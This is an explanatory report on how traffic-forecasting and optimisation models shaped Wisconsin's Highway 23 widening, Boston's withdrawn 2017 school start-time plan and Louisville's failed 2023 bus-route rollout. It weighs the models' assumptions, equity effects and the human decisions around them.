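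The state appealed, but the U.S. Department of Transportation did not. Easterbrook (2017), in *1000 Friends of Wisconsin Incorporated v. United States Department of Transportation*, dismissed the appeal for the Seventh Circuit without deciding whether the explanation of the forecast was adequate. The cancelled approval was federal, so the federal department would remain bound by the ruling whatever the outcome of Wisconsin's appeal. The majority thought the state could still widen the road with its own money. Judge Feinerman disagreed, accepting the state's argument that it could not build the road even at its own expense because it also needed the cancelled document for other federal permits, including those for wetlands.

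### What Wisconsin built

WisDOT and the Federal Highway Administration began a new environmental study in August 2017. They counted traffic again that summer and moved the forecast year to 2040, and WisDOT replaced some of the forecast's variables with ones specific to the corridor. The new forecasts were lower than those of 2014, so WisDOT (2018) reconsidered two-lane designs it had rejected. The passing-lane design, and a hybrid with four lanes on only part of the route, now met WisDOT's criteria for traffic operations but did not fully meet the project's other criteria.

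The agencies signed a new decision on 15 October 2018, again choosing four lanes. WisDOT dates the start of construction to 13 May 2019. The new lanes opened in autumn 2022 and the project finished the following spring, according to WisDOT's *Project Overview*. The approved design included two interchanges, roundabouts and frontage roads, and the FHWA also lists measures to manage storm water and extend walking and cycling trails.

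Safety had been one of the project's stated purposes since 2004. Radio Plus' *Gov. Evers joins DOT and community leaders celebrating Hwy 23 improvements* (2022) reports 887 crashes on the highway in the 20 years before construction, with 340 injuries and 11 deaths. These crashes are a serious reason to change the road, but the figures do not show how many crashes passing lanes would have prevented.

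The lawsuit forced the agencies to redo the forecast and reconsider cheaper designs, but it did not save the land beside the road, an outcome NEPA allows. The public did get a more honest account of the choice, because the agencies could no longer reject passing lanes by arguing that the lanes would not handle the traffic.

### Induced travel

Induced travel is the extra driving people do because a better road has made driving easier. They may make trips they would otherwise have skipped, choose a more distant shop or drive instead of taking the bus. Over time, some may move further from work.

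A model leaves out most of this if planners use the same trip table with and without the new lanes. The assignment step can move cars from one road to another, but it cannot add trips or change which town a driver goes to. The figures in the example table are for the same imagined highway as before, on the assumption that widening it leads to 300 extra car trips.

| Situation | Cars on highway | Cars on back road | Minutes per trip |
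|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before widening | 1,000 | 200 | 23.0 |
| After widening, same trip table | 1,200 | 0 | 20.4 |
| After widening, with 300 extra trips | 1,500 | 0 | 20.9 |

The original drivers now save 2.1 minutes each instead of 2.6, which reduces their total saving from 52 hours to 41. The extra trips also have some value to the people who make them. But the road carries 25% more cars, and the people who live beside it have to put up with their noise and fumes.

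WisDOT's forecasting method accounted for drivers who take other routes when Highway 23 is congested, but apparently not for the new or longer trips people make when a road is less congested. The opponents objected to this omission and also to the forecast as too high. Both objections could be right, because a model can overestimate the traffic that would exist without new lanes and still leave out the traffic those lanes create.

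The court ruled for the agencies on this point. The EIS acknowledged that a wider road would lead to more driving and somewhat higher emissions, and it noted that a recent bypass in Fond du Lac had generated new trips. The opponents had not identified an established way to calculate how much extra driving to expect on Highway 23. As far as the court could tell, induced travel would affect only air quality, which the EIS had discussed. That view seems too narrow, since extra cars also make a road noisier and harder to cross.

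In *Advanced models can't replace sound judgment*, Murphy quotes a U.S. Department of Transportation guide warning that traditional four-step models have difficulty accounting for the full effects of new road capacity on travel and land use. The guide adds that they may also respond too little to walking and cycling projects. Murphy reports that state agencies in California, Colorado and Minnesota are exploring simpler tools, such as California's induced travel calculator.

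### How far to trust a forecast

The fairest test of a traffic forecast is to compare it with counts on the finished road in the forecast year, which is not yet possible for the Highway 23 forecasts for 2035 and 2040. But the agencies lowered their forecast twice, before the 2014 EIS and again in 2018. This suggests the earlier figures were too high, as opponents had argued, but it does not confirm the opponents' prediction of a long decline in driving.

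The wider evidence from Wisconsin is weaker. WPR's *Environmental Group Says DOT Inflates Traffic Estimates To Justify Highway Construction* reports that 1000 Friends of Wisconsin examined the forecasts for 11 highway expansions and found that they assumed significant growth although actual traffic was flat or falling. The group opposes such projects, and 11 of them cannot establish how accurate the state's forecasts are in general. Murphy also presents a chart comparing projected and actual total driving, and argues that models have often been wrong. But errors in a total do not show how far off the forecast for a particular road was, since errors on different roads can cancel out.

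Modellers can reply that planners who reject a model still have to forecast. Someone who expects from experience that a road will be full in 20 years is also making a prediction, which may be worse than the model's and is harder to check. According to an internal WisDOT email, legislators had added Highway 23 to the budget behind closed doors, so opponents had no published traffic assumptions to test. With a model, they could at least ask what would happen if the population grew a third as fast.

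This is a good argument for using models, but not for relying on a single number from one. A forecast would be more useful if agencies ran it with several growth rates and showed the traffic volume at which each design would fail. If passing lanes worked in most of those runs, officials would need a different reason to reject them. Murphy goes further and argues that agencies should decide what kind of transport system they want and use models as one tool to achieve it, instead of predicting traffic and building for it.

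### Who bears the harm

Even an accurate forecast of total traffic does not show whether a road harms some groups more than others. In mid-2022, federal policy required state transport departments to consider whether a project would disproportionately harm low-income or minority communities. Between May and July that year, Yarbrough and Smith-Colin interviewed 19 practitioners at 14 of these departments. The practitioners had two to 30 years of experience in this work, with a median of 13.

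Staff disagreed about what "disproportionate" meant. One called the assessment a "smell test" and another "a little black box". A third said that no general understanding of the term passed from one person to the next. Several wanted clearer federal guidance, although some also valued the freedom to use their own judgement. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it shows that experienced staff could assess the same kind of harm in different ways.

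Most practitioners started with census data, which can be out of date and is often too coarse in rural areas. Some also surveyed people door to door or asked residents what mattered to them. Others said colleagues looked at the data without visiting the community. One manager with no specialist on her staff was teaching herself the subject as she worked.

The boundaries of the zones can also change the result, a difficulty known as the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose that 400 people live beside a planned road and 240 of them, or 60%, have low incomes. If an analyst combines their neighbourhood with a suburb of 1,600 people, 80 of whom have low incomes, the share falls to 16%, which hides the high proportion of low-income residents beside the road.

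Many agencies use a threshold to decide when to look more closely. One practitioner's department had recently lowered its threshold from 40% of residents to 15%. The combined zone in the example would not meet the old threshold and would barely meet the new one. Researchers whom Yarbrough and Smith-Colin cite recommend repeating the analysis with different boundaries. This is quick on a computer, and a reviewer should be suspicious of any finding that depends on one map.

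### A language model in front of the traffic model

Traffic models are difficult to operate, which limits who can question their results. *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (Lee, Kim and Sohn, 2026) describes a system that lets people without training use one by asking questions in ordinary language, such as how to reduce congestion within a certain budget. The language model turns the request into a planning problem and uses AequilibraE, an open-source traffic program, to calculate which roads cars will take. It then uses the results to propose a better plan, and repeats the process until the user accepts one or the search reaches a set limit.

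The system's main technical addition is a method for calculating how slight changes to each road's capacity or another input would affect the result. Without it, the language model would have to try many changes and run a new traffic assignment for each. The method finds the effects of all these changes at once from one completed assignment and one further calculation. The language model can then look for improvements in the most promising direction.

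The researchers set two tasks on a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way road links. One task is to divide a budget for extra capacity among the roads. The other is to adjust the 0.15 and the 4 in the volume-delay formula, separately for each link, until the model reproduces traffic counts on 58 congested links. The researchers generated those counts with the same kind of model, without measurement errors. Success would show that the system can solve the equations, but not that it can predict traffic on a real road 20 years ahead.

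Such a system could help a group like 1000 Friends of Wisconsin test an agency's figures without hiring a modeller. It also logs its calculations, and with a published log like that, the court would have had answers to some of its questions about Highway 23. But the traffic assignment starts from a fixed trip table, so it does not include induced travel. Somebody still has to supply the number of future trips and decide what the system should minimise. If the user asks only for less congestion, the language model's search will not take into account whether the new lanes cut a street in two.

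## Boston's school timetable: an optimised plan the public rejected

As with roads, planners of school buses must decide what a program should minimise, but families see the effects much sooner. In 2016 Boston's school district spent about $120 million taking nearly 30,000 students to some 230 schools in 650 buses. That was more than a tenth of its budget, according to *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. Schools start at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus can serve several each morning. Most of these times date from 1990. Schools were supposed to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced the policy.

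In spring 2017 the district held a contest for two programs, one to plan efficient and punctual bus routes and one to set start times that were fair, saved money and took account of what families had said. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won both parts. The district adopted their routes that autumn. It published new start times in December and withdrew them about two weeks later, after protests. Both programs are optimisation algorithms rather than AI in the current sense.

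### How the program plans bus routes

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the method, which they call BiRD. The journal *PNAS* published the final version as *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*. It has four steps:

1. Assign students to stops. Each student has a list of allowed stops, and a student who needs collection at home has only one, the front door. For each school, the program minimises the number of stops + *w* × the total walking distance, where *w* is a weight that people choose. A small *w* gives fewer stops and longer walks.
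2. Join stops into trips. The program starts a trip at a random stop and keeps adding whichever stop gives the shortest trip, until the bus is full or the ride would be too long. It repeats this many times, then selects trips that together serve every stop. By varying how much the students' riding time counts, it produces several alternative sets of trips for each school.
3. Choose one set of trips for each school, so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible.
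4. Give each bus an itinerary for the morning and afternoon.

The third step is the main innovation. A set of short trips may require more buses at one school but free them in time to serve another. In tests on invented districts, letting the program choose between two sets of trips for each school cut the number of buses by 20%. On published test problems, BiRD's plans used about 4% fewer buses on average than those from earlier methods.

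A bus that has served school A can go on to serve school B if:

arrival time at A + unloading time + drive to B's first stop + length of B's trip ≤ arrival time at B

The arrival times depend on when the schools start, so start times have a large effect on how many buses a city needs.

With Boston's existing start times, the program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had planned by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year to make the change easier. Bertsimas and colleagues put the saving at almost $5 million a year and report that the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a paper on the project, reports that the district used the program two years in a row. Anyone can check these results by counting the buses and timing the rides.

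### Adding the start times

The district's operations chief said there were 1.8 octodecillion possible timetables, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). That is the number of ways to give 120 schools one of three start times each (3¹²⁰). No computer could plan a full set of bus routes for every one, so the researchers used a quicker score for how well two trips fit together. If a bus has a gap of *g* minutes between them, and *T* is the longest gap worth considering, the score is:

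−(1 − *g* ÷ *T*)

The score is zero if the gap is longer than *T* or the bus cannot reach the second trip in time. Lower scores are better. If *T* is 30 minutes, a gap of zero scores −1 and a gap of ten minutes scores about −0.67. Adding up the scores for every pair of trips at two schools gives a transport cost for each combination of their start times. Another term spreads schools across the morning because, without it, the program put too few schools in the early and late slots.

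The full objective function is a weighted sum of this transport cost and the district's other aims. The district consulted the public from 2016 and settled on four aims: start more high schools after 8:00, have fewer elementary schools finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education students, and save money for classrooms. It also wanted to achieve them fairly. To find a good timetable, the program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

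The model can measure fairness between two groups of schools as:

(average cost for group 1 − average cost for group 2)²

Here "cost" means how bad a school's start time is by whatever measure the district chooses. The result is zero whenever both groups have equally good or equally bad times, so other parts of the objective function have to prevent an equal but worse timetable.

The researchers also described an optional penalty for moving a school away from its current time. But Goodman reports that the district put other priorities ahead of several goals, including "minimizing overall change in the system". The district could see how much each school's time would change, but it gave little or no weight to the disruption.

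### Two schools and one bus

Suppose two elementary schools, Ash and Birch, each have 200 pupils, a school day of six hours and 40 minutes, and one busload of pupils to bring in. After arriving at one school, a bus takes five minutes to unload, 20 minutes to reach the other school's first stop and 35 minutes to complete the second trip, so it arrives at the second school an hour after it arrived at the first.

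| Ash | Birch | Buses needed |
|---|---|---:|
| 8:30–3:10 | 8:30–3:10 | 2 |
| 7:30–2:10 | 8:30–3:10 | 1 |
| 8:30–3:10 | 9:30–4:10 | 1 |

Boston's saving of almost $5 million from 50 buses is about $100,000 a bus. Moving either Ash or Birch would save that much, but moving Birch would make an elementary school finish after 4:00, so a program that penalises late finishes moves Ash to 7:30.

All 200 Ash pupils now start an hour earlier, including those who walk. If 60 families each pay $10 for an extra hour of childcare on 180 school days, together they spend $108,000 a year, more than the bus costs. The program's calculation includes only the district's saving. If planners added a penalty of more than $500 a year for each pupil whose start moved by an hour, the program would keep both schools starting at 8:30 and use the second bus.

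Boston's plan involved the same conflict on a larger scale. The district wanted high schools to start after 8:00 and elementary schools to finish before 4:00. But to keep reusing buses, it needed some schools to start early, and most of those would have to be elementary schools.

### Who would have started earlier or later

The School Committee, the district's governing board, unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017. The district published the times for individual schools the next day. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a news explainer, reports that 84% of the 125 schools, or 105, would have new start times. According to WBUR, 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later.

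The table's figures for high schools and late finishes come from Bertsimas and colleagues. The figures by race are the district's, as reported in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

| Group | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary students starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
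| Black elementary students starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

The old timetable also favoured wealthier families. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and its average elementary start time, so children in richer areas usually started later. Economically disadvantaged high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. According to the news explainer, the district analysed the plan and found that its changes did not correlate with race or socioeconomic status.

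The plan would have removed most of the racial gap in early elementary school starts by making them more common for every group. The share of white children with early starts would have risen most, by nearly 40 percentage points. But white students make up only about 15% of the district, so if elementary schools have a similar mix, most of the additional early starts would have gone to children of other races.

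Supporters and opponents also used different figures. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the second part of Goodman's essay, states that about 54% of students in each major racial group, seemingly across all grades, would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* counts only elementary students, and states that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino children and almost 80% of Asian children would have started outside that hour. Both can be right, because high schools would have taken many of the popular times. QUEST, a parents' group, asked in *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times* whether a plan that spreads hardship equally is a good plan.

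### What the district asked parents

Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the changes, and more than 80 parents, students and officials signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting on 13 December. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". At Mendell Elementary School, the school day would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10. A single mother of five told the committee she already could not afford after-school programmes. One YMCA charged more than $700 a month for two children, according to the news explainer, which is a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

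Opponents argued that the district had ignored family life and consulted people too late. Boston Public Schools said in November 2017 that it had heard from the parents of about 7,500 students and from 2,100 staff in a survey, and had held 17 meetings. But Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, an article for the Boston Education Justice Alliance, objected that parents had supported later start times for high schools without being asked whether they would accept earlier ones for elementary schools in return.

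The survey record partly supports this objection. Parents and staff scored every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7, so they could give 7:15 a low score. They generally preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30, so the district should have expected early starts to be unpopular. But scoring times one by one does not show whether a parent would accept 7:15 for a six-year-old so that teenagers could sleep later, or how much changing its routine would burden a family.

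The researchers also rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This kept people who scored everything high or low from distorting the average, but it also hid how strongly people felt. A parent who slightly preferred 8:30 to 7:15 could look the same as one who would lose a job over the change.

The district eventually stopped trying to maximise the average survey score because every start time had supporters and critics at every school, and even a small rise in the score would have required dozens more buses. This was a reasonable response to disagreement about preferred times, but it did not justify leaving out how much start times would change, which the model could have included without asking about preferences.

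A closer human review might also have caught some individual cases. The Henderson School teaches students with special medical and behavioural needs alongside other students, from kindergarten to the end of high school. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students, and wanted high schools to start later. Yet the plan moved Henderson's start time from 8:30 to 7:15. One of its pupils was a three-year-old who travelled with a nurse and needed almost two hours to get ready. A parent asked WBUR whether anybody had considered taking the school out of the calculation. On its website, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but it did not offer to recalculate an individual school's start time.

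Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school's time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The program already works from a list of allowed times for each school, so planners could have applied this limit just by deleting the times more than an hour from the current one. They could then have shown the public how many extra buses the limit required.

### Did better-off parents block a fairer timetable?

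Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, at first sided with the protesters. He and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts wrote a newspaper article arguing that people should blame the officials who set the priorities, not the algorithm. It appeared on 22 December 2017, the day the district withdrew the plan.

Ito changed his mind after meeting the MIT researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that the plan was better for most people and that families who already had good start times helped to defeat it. He doubts that privileged families would give up those times voluntarily. This revised view is his own, whereas the ACLU article had supported the protesting parents.

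Some of the evidence fits his account. Wealthier neighbourhoods had later elementary starts, and white children were the least likely to start before 8:00. The MIT team noticed that most critics at the School Committee meeting came from richer parts of the city. Withdrawing the plan also preserved the unfairness in the old start times. WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports that when the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan, he said the existing timetable contained "institutional inequities".

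But the Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also opposed the plan. In a joint letter with other civil-rights groups, it argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. Such parents would find it harder to collect a child at 1:55 or pay for care until the evening. Early starts could therefore be harder on families of colour even if they were shared equally by race, and the district's comparison of start times by race did not measure this.

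The photograph is weak evidence of what poorer families wanted, because people with inflexible jobs or no childcare are less likely to attend an evening meeting. Survey response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not show whether families with different incomes wanted different times for their younger children. Ito would need that information to show that the plan suited poorer families better overall.

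The benefit to teenagers is clearer, since many more would have started after 8:00. The researchers cite evidence that early starts do the most harm to economically disadvantaged students. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* still supports later start times for high schools, but asks the district to limit the disruption to students' jobs, after-school activities and care of younger siblings. It also asks that any assessment of racial equity consider more than whether start times are distributed equally.

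The evidence is stronger for the complaint about family life and late consultation than for the claim that better-off parents blocked a fairer plan. Privileged families may have had more influence, but the civil-rights groups' objections would remain even if none of those families had protested. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes Chang explaining that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. Ito himself accepts that parents did not know everything the program took into account.

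Goodman thinks a gradual introduction and a chance to try the model might have made the plan more acceptable. The contest had not asked for a tool that would let the public try it. Ito describes a later Boston Globe simulation that let readers change the weight given to cost, parents' preferences and students' health. It might have helped before the vote, although seeing the trade-offs would not have made an early start easier for a parent with fixed working hours. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) called the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" that computing power could not solve.

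### After the withdrawal

The district kept the computer-planned bus routes but gave up the larger savings that new start times would have allowed. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated these savings at up to $18 million, while Goodman gives a figure of up to $15 million. When it was allowed to change start times, the program had found a timetable that needed only 450 buses.

Boston Public Schools' *New School Bell Times 2018 2019* lists an 8:30 start for Henderson again and a 4:10 finish for several elementary schools. The families who had feared an early start kept their routines, but some young children still went home late.

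K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team kept working with the district on transport. The project also led to school-transport software from Dynamic Ideas, a company Bertsimas started (INFORMS, *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*). Dynamic Ideas' school-transport business trades as AlphaRoute. The school district in Louisville, Kentucky, later hired AlphaRoute because of a bus driver shortage (Hurst, 2023, *Don't throw technology at it*).

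## Louisville's bus routes in August 2023: an optimised plan that failed in use

Boston withdrew its new start times before any school used them, but Louisville's school district carried out a similar plan. Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers the city and the surrounding county, hired AlphaRoute to redesign its start times and bus routes together. The plan took effect on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. The last child got home at 10 p.m., according to Government Technology's *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools* (2023), and the district then cancelled more than a week of classes.

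The fullest account is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an independent audit by Prismatic Services that the district commissioned. The auditors did 101 interviews, visited 32 schools and received 109 responses to a survey of principals. Staff had kept few notes of meetings or the reasons for decisions, so parts of the account depend on memory. AlphaRoute and the district both dispute some of it.

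Some early reports blamed AI. WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI* quotes the company as saying that AI "has not once been a part of our work with JCPS". AlphaRoute's website advertised AI that could suggest route changes, but the company had told the school board that its proposals came from algorithms and mathematical modelling within limits agreed with the district. The method it described is an optimisation algorithm, the same kind of program used in Boston.

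### Three changes on the same day

The district was short of drivers. It had cut about 200 bus routes over the six or seven years to 2021, and it had 731 routes at the end of the 2022–23 school year. Staff wanted 600 routes and 650 drivers for August 2023, but by November 2022 they expected to have only about 550 drivers. The auditors found no sign that staff shared this estimate with the school board.

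A new school choice plan increased the demand for buses. Before the plan, many children in west Louisville had to attend schools far from home. District staff told the board in 2020 that 94% of students of colour had to leave their community for school, compared with 6% of white students. The new plan, which the board approved in June 2022, let families in west Louisville choose a school nearby or one further away. It began with children entering kindergarten, sixth grade and ninth grade, while most others stayed at their existing schools, so buses had to serve the old and new school boundaries at the same time. Staff estimated that this would take 100 more routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modelling. The board apparently saw neither figure before it voted.

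To cover more routes with fewer drivers, the district replaced its two main start times with three: 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. It also gave 33 schools one of six other times. Staff had planned to move a small number of schools in August 2022, which would have given them a chance to find faults on a few routes before every family depended on the plan. They decided instead to make all three changes together a year later.

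The transport department's staff had more than 100 years of combined experience in running school buses, but they had little part in the planning. Their director asked to join the work on start times and routes months before the changes took effect. District leaders refused and relied instead on the head of the mapping office, who had once worked in the department, and on a retired chief of staff. Some staff told the auditors that the director was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, or that transport specialists would not be objective.

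The district also chose AlphaRoute without seeking competing bids, under contracts and purchases totalling $858,167. Prismatic Services found no evidence that staff had checked the company's references. School districts in Cincinnati and Columbus, both within a day's drive, had already had trouble putting AlphaRoute's plans into use. Boston's district has said it made only limited use of the company's routing software.

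### The settings behind the timetable

AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet of questions about its aims and constraints. The district answered that it wanted greater efficiency so it could give students later starts at middle and high schools, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its reply, AlphaRoute listed fewer buses and changes to start times but did not mention crowding or ride length.

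The company also changed several of the district's settings. The table shows the answers for the first of the district's scenarios.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a transfer depot | Until all the buses arrive | 5 minutes |
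| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | More than the old target of 60 minutes | 70 minutes, or 90 to magnet schools |

(Magnet schools offer specialised programmes and take students from across the district.)

Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and collects 50 children. The stops take about 20 minutes by the district's figures and about ten by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures are right, the bus reaches its first school ten minutes later than planned, which is five minutes after the bell. If it has two more runs like this and no spare time between them, it arrives 15 minutes after the second school's bell and 25 minutes after the third's.

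The district's question marks suggest that whoever filled in the form was guessing. Drivers could have provided the answers by timing their stops for a morning, but the planners did not ask them. The spreadsheet also had no question about special-education transport, although loading a child in a wheelchair takes much longer. The food services department had no meaningful part in the planning either. Cafeteria staff could have pointed out that children who arrive five minutes before the bell have no time for school breakfast.

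### How the plan built in delays

The district's settings allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after the dismissal bell. Some staff said they had meant this only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its January 2023 draft. An optimisation algorithm will use all of such an allowance if that saves a bus, unless its objective function penalises waiting. Principals would have known that somebody has to supervise children for those 40 minutes, but most of those surveyed said they had no part in the planning or received instructions without a chance to comment.

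The plan also sent some buses to several schools with the same start time. Bus 1332 served three schools that all started at 7:40. The auditors saw it leave the first school at 6:50, after dropping off its children. In the afternoon, such a bus cannot be at every school when the bell rings, so some children must wait.

Drivers had been used to two runs each morning and two each afternoon. By January 2024, most buses had three morning runs, and 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had four or five. The six extra start times were meant to allow more runs, but only 17 buses used them to serve four or more start times in a morning. The timetable also left 28 of 62 middle and high schools starting before 8:30, although later starts for teenagers were one of the plan's aims. The auditors looked at a map and found schools whose start times could be swapped, such as Atherton High School (7:40) and nearby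 elementary schools (9:40).

#### Different buses in the morning and afternoon

AlphaRoute gave most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon so that each bus would be used more fully. It expected this to reduce the number of buses by 10%. The children on one morning bus could be split among two or three buses on the way home, often with a different driver. Prismatic Services estimated that as many as 90% of runs worked this way. The practice was new to Louisville, and transport staff could have warned how much it would confuse families and drivers.

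The plan also cut the share of runs that used depots, where buses meet and children change to the one for their school, from between 50% and 70% to less than 20%, and nobody recorded why. In February 2022 the transport director had told the board that the district would need 500 more drivers without depots. Depots only work if the buses arrive within a few minutes of each other. One principal described students who rode 20 minutes to a depot, waited 40 minutes and then took another bus to homes 15 minutes from their school.

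The buses drove 45% further in December 2023 than in December 2022. The auditors thought fewer depots and separate afternoon runs were probably the main reasons, although the school choice plan may also have contributed.

#### Seats for children who did not ride

About 63,000 students were eligible for a bus, and the plan apparently provided a seat for each one. In December 2023, drivers counted about 51,000 riders. Some of the other students may have stopped riding because the buses were so often late, but a state report had shown about 50,000 daily riders the year before. The district had been telling the public that it carried 67,000, according to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office*.

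Districts with reliable ridership counts often assign more students to a bus than it has seats, because some never ride. In one district, the list for a high-school bus may have 150 names. This can eliminate many routes, but if a district underestimates ridership, children are left at the stop. Coordinators at Louisville's bus yards probably had such counts or could have got them from drivers. AlphaRoute did not request ridership data until June 2023, after the board had approved the start times, and the district apparently sent it only a list of eligible students. One district leader told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling".

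#### Stops and directions

Some stops were unsafe to reach. One required two students to cross Bardstown Road, a large road with no crosswalk. Another required walking through a commercial area with incomplete pavement. Government Technology reports that some students had to walk half a mile along a road with no pavement to catch a 6 a.m. bus for a 100-minute ride. The spreadsheet set a limit on walking distance, but that limit treated half a mile through quiet streets the same as half a mile along a main road. A parent or driver would have seen the difference immediately, but families could not look up their stops until 24 July, about two weeks before school began.

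Other stops were in the wrong place because the data did not show where children went after school. A principal reported that a bus left 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre on the first day. School staff would have known where the children were going.

Drivers also struggled with the directions. They were used to route sheets of about 12 pages, but the new ones had more than 30, and one sample had 44. The extra pages mixed details about individual students with the directions. The sheets lacked directions from the bus yard to the first stop, and from a school to the start of the next run. Some required drivers to turn round in the middle of a street or to enter roads they would have to reverse out of. One route crossed into Indiana and doubled back.

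A rehearsal would have exposed many of these faults, but drivers got no more practice time than usual. A full rehearsal is possible even for a large fleet. *Kentucky School Bus Drivers Rehearse 640 Routes Ahead of New School Year* (Acevedo, 2026) reports on one in the same state.

### What people noticed before the first day

During the winter, AlphaRoute sent the district lists of proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road. In one update, it said that students would walk further and spend longer on the bus, but not how many students or how much longer. District leaders could not tell from this whether the routes would work, and did not insist on more detail.

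AlphaRoute and the auditors disagree about when the routes were ready. According to Prismatic Services, the district had expected most of them in March, but received a first version in May, an incomplete set on 10 July and the final set around 17 July. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company had meant the May version to be final. He said the district then asked for a new plan and did not supply the data until mid-June. Emails show that a district manager sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June, and that AlphaRoute's plan was ready on 7 July and in its software on 10 July.

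Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) includes a reply from Tatia Prieto, the founder of Prismatic Services, who said that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking where the stops were. A district email from May supports her, describing the files as the "first round of routing". The June emails support Hanlon's claim that the district sent new data late. The agreement for this work set no delivery date that could settle the argument. The transport coordinators did not see the final routes until July, and then worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them.

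Many people noticed problems once they saw the routes. In the principals' survey, 77% said they had major concerns from the start, and another 20% had a few concerns. But 59% did not see their school's routes until August. Of the 101 principals with concerns, all but seven told someone. When staff at one school pointed out that buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, central office staff essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school". Several days before 9 August, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they assigned only the usual number of staff to the telephone line for parents.

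The principals and coordinators who saw faults in the routes had no authority to reject or delay the plan, and the leaders who could have done so went ahead. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, does not explain the failure well, because so many people recognised that the routes were wrong.

### 9 August and the weeks after

On 9 August, 68% of the morning arrivals recorded by GPS came after the opening bell. The share was 45% at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40, as one would expect if delays carried over from one run to the next. In the afternoon, 57% of arrivals came after the dismissal bell, and 16% were more than 45 minutes late. Some of these may be false readings, because the district had not properly set up the GPS boundaries around its schools.

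Elementary and middle schools reopened on 18 August and high schools on 21 August, so students missed six or seven weekdays. Soon after the reopening, the last child was getting home at about 7 p.m. In December, 76% of the principals surveyed said transport was worse than the year before.

The failure also weakened the school choice plan. Several families in west Louisville had chosen a distant school but switched to one nearby because the district had no bus for them. One staff member recorded 57 requests to change schools because of transport, although the district later found a bus for some of these children.

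### The company's and district's replies

AlphaRoute and the district's superintendent, Marty Pollio, initially blamed about 5,000 stops that district staff had added in July and August. AlphaRoute said that staff had not updated many of the times to allow for them. Prismatic Services concluded that most of the additions corrected omissions in AlphaRoute's plan. It estimated that staff needed:

- 3,000 stops for 1,500 students who had stayed at their old schools
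- 1,250 for students who had only a morning or an afternoon stop
- 200 for two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois, that the plan had mostly left out
- 568 for other reasons, such as daycare centres and overloaded buses

These estimates total 5,018, but neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell the auditors exactly why staff had added each group of stops.

Hanlon called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop. AlphaRoute's complaint about the times could still be right, because even a necessary stop makes a bus late if nobody allows time for it. Coordinators added the stops mostly by hand and estimated the extra driving time with Google Maps or Waze. They had no easy way to find out which yard to call if a child's morning and afternoon buses came from different yards.

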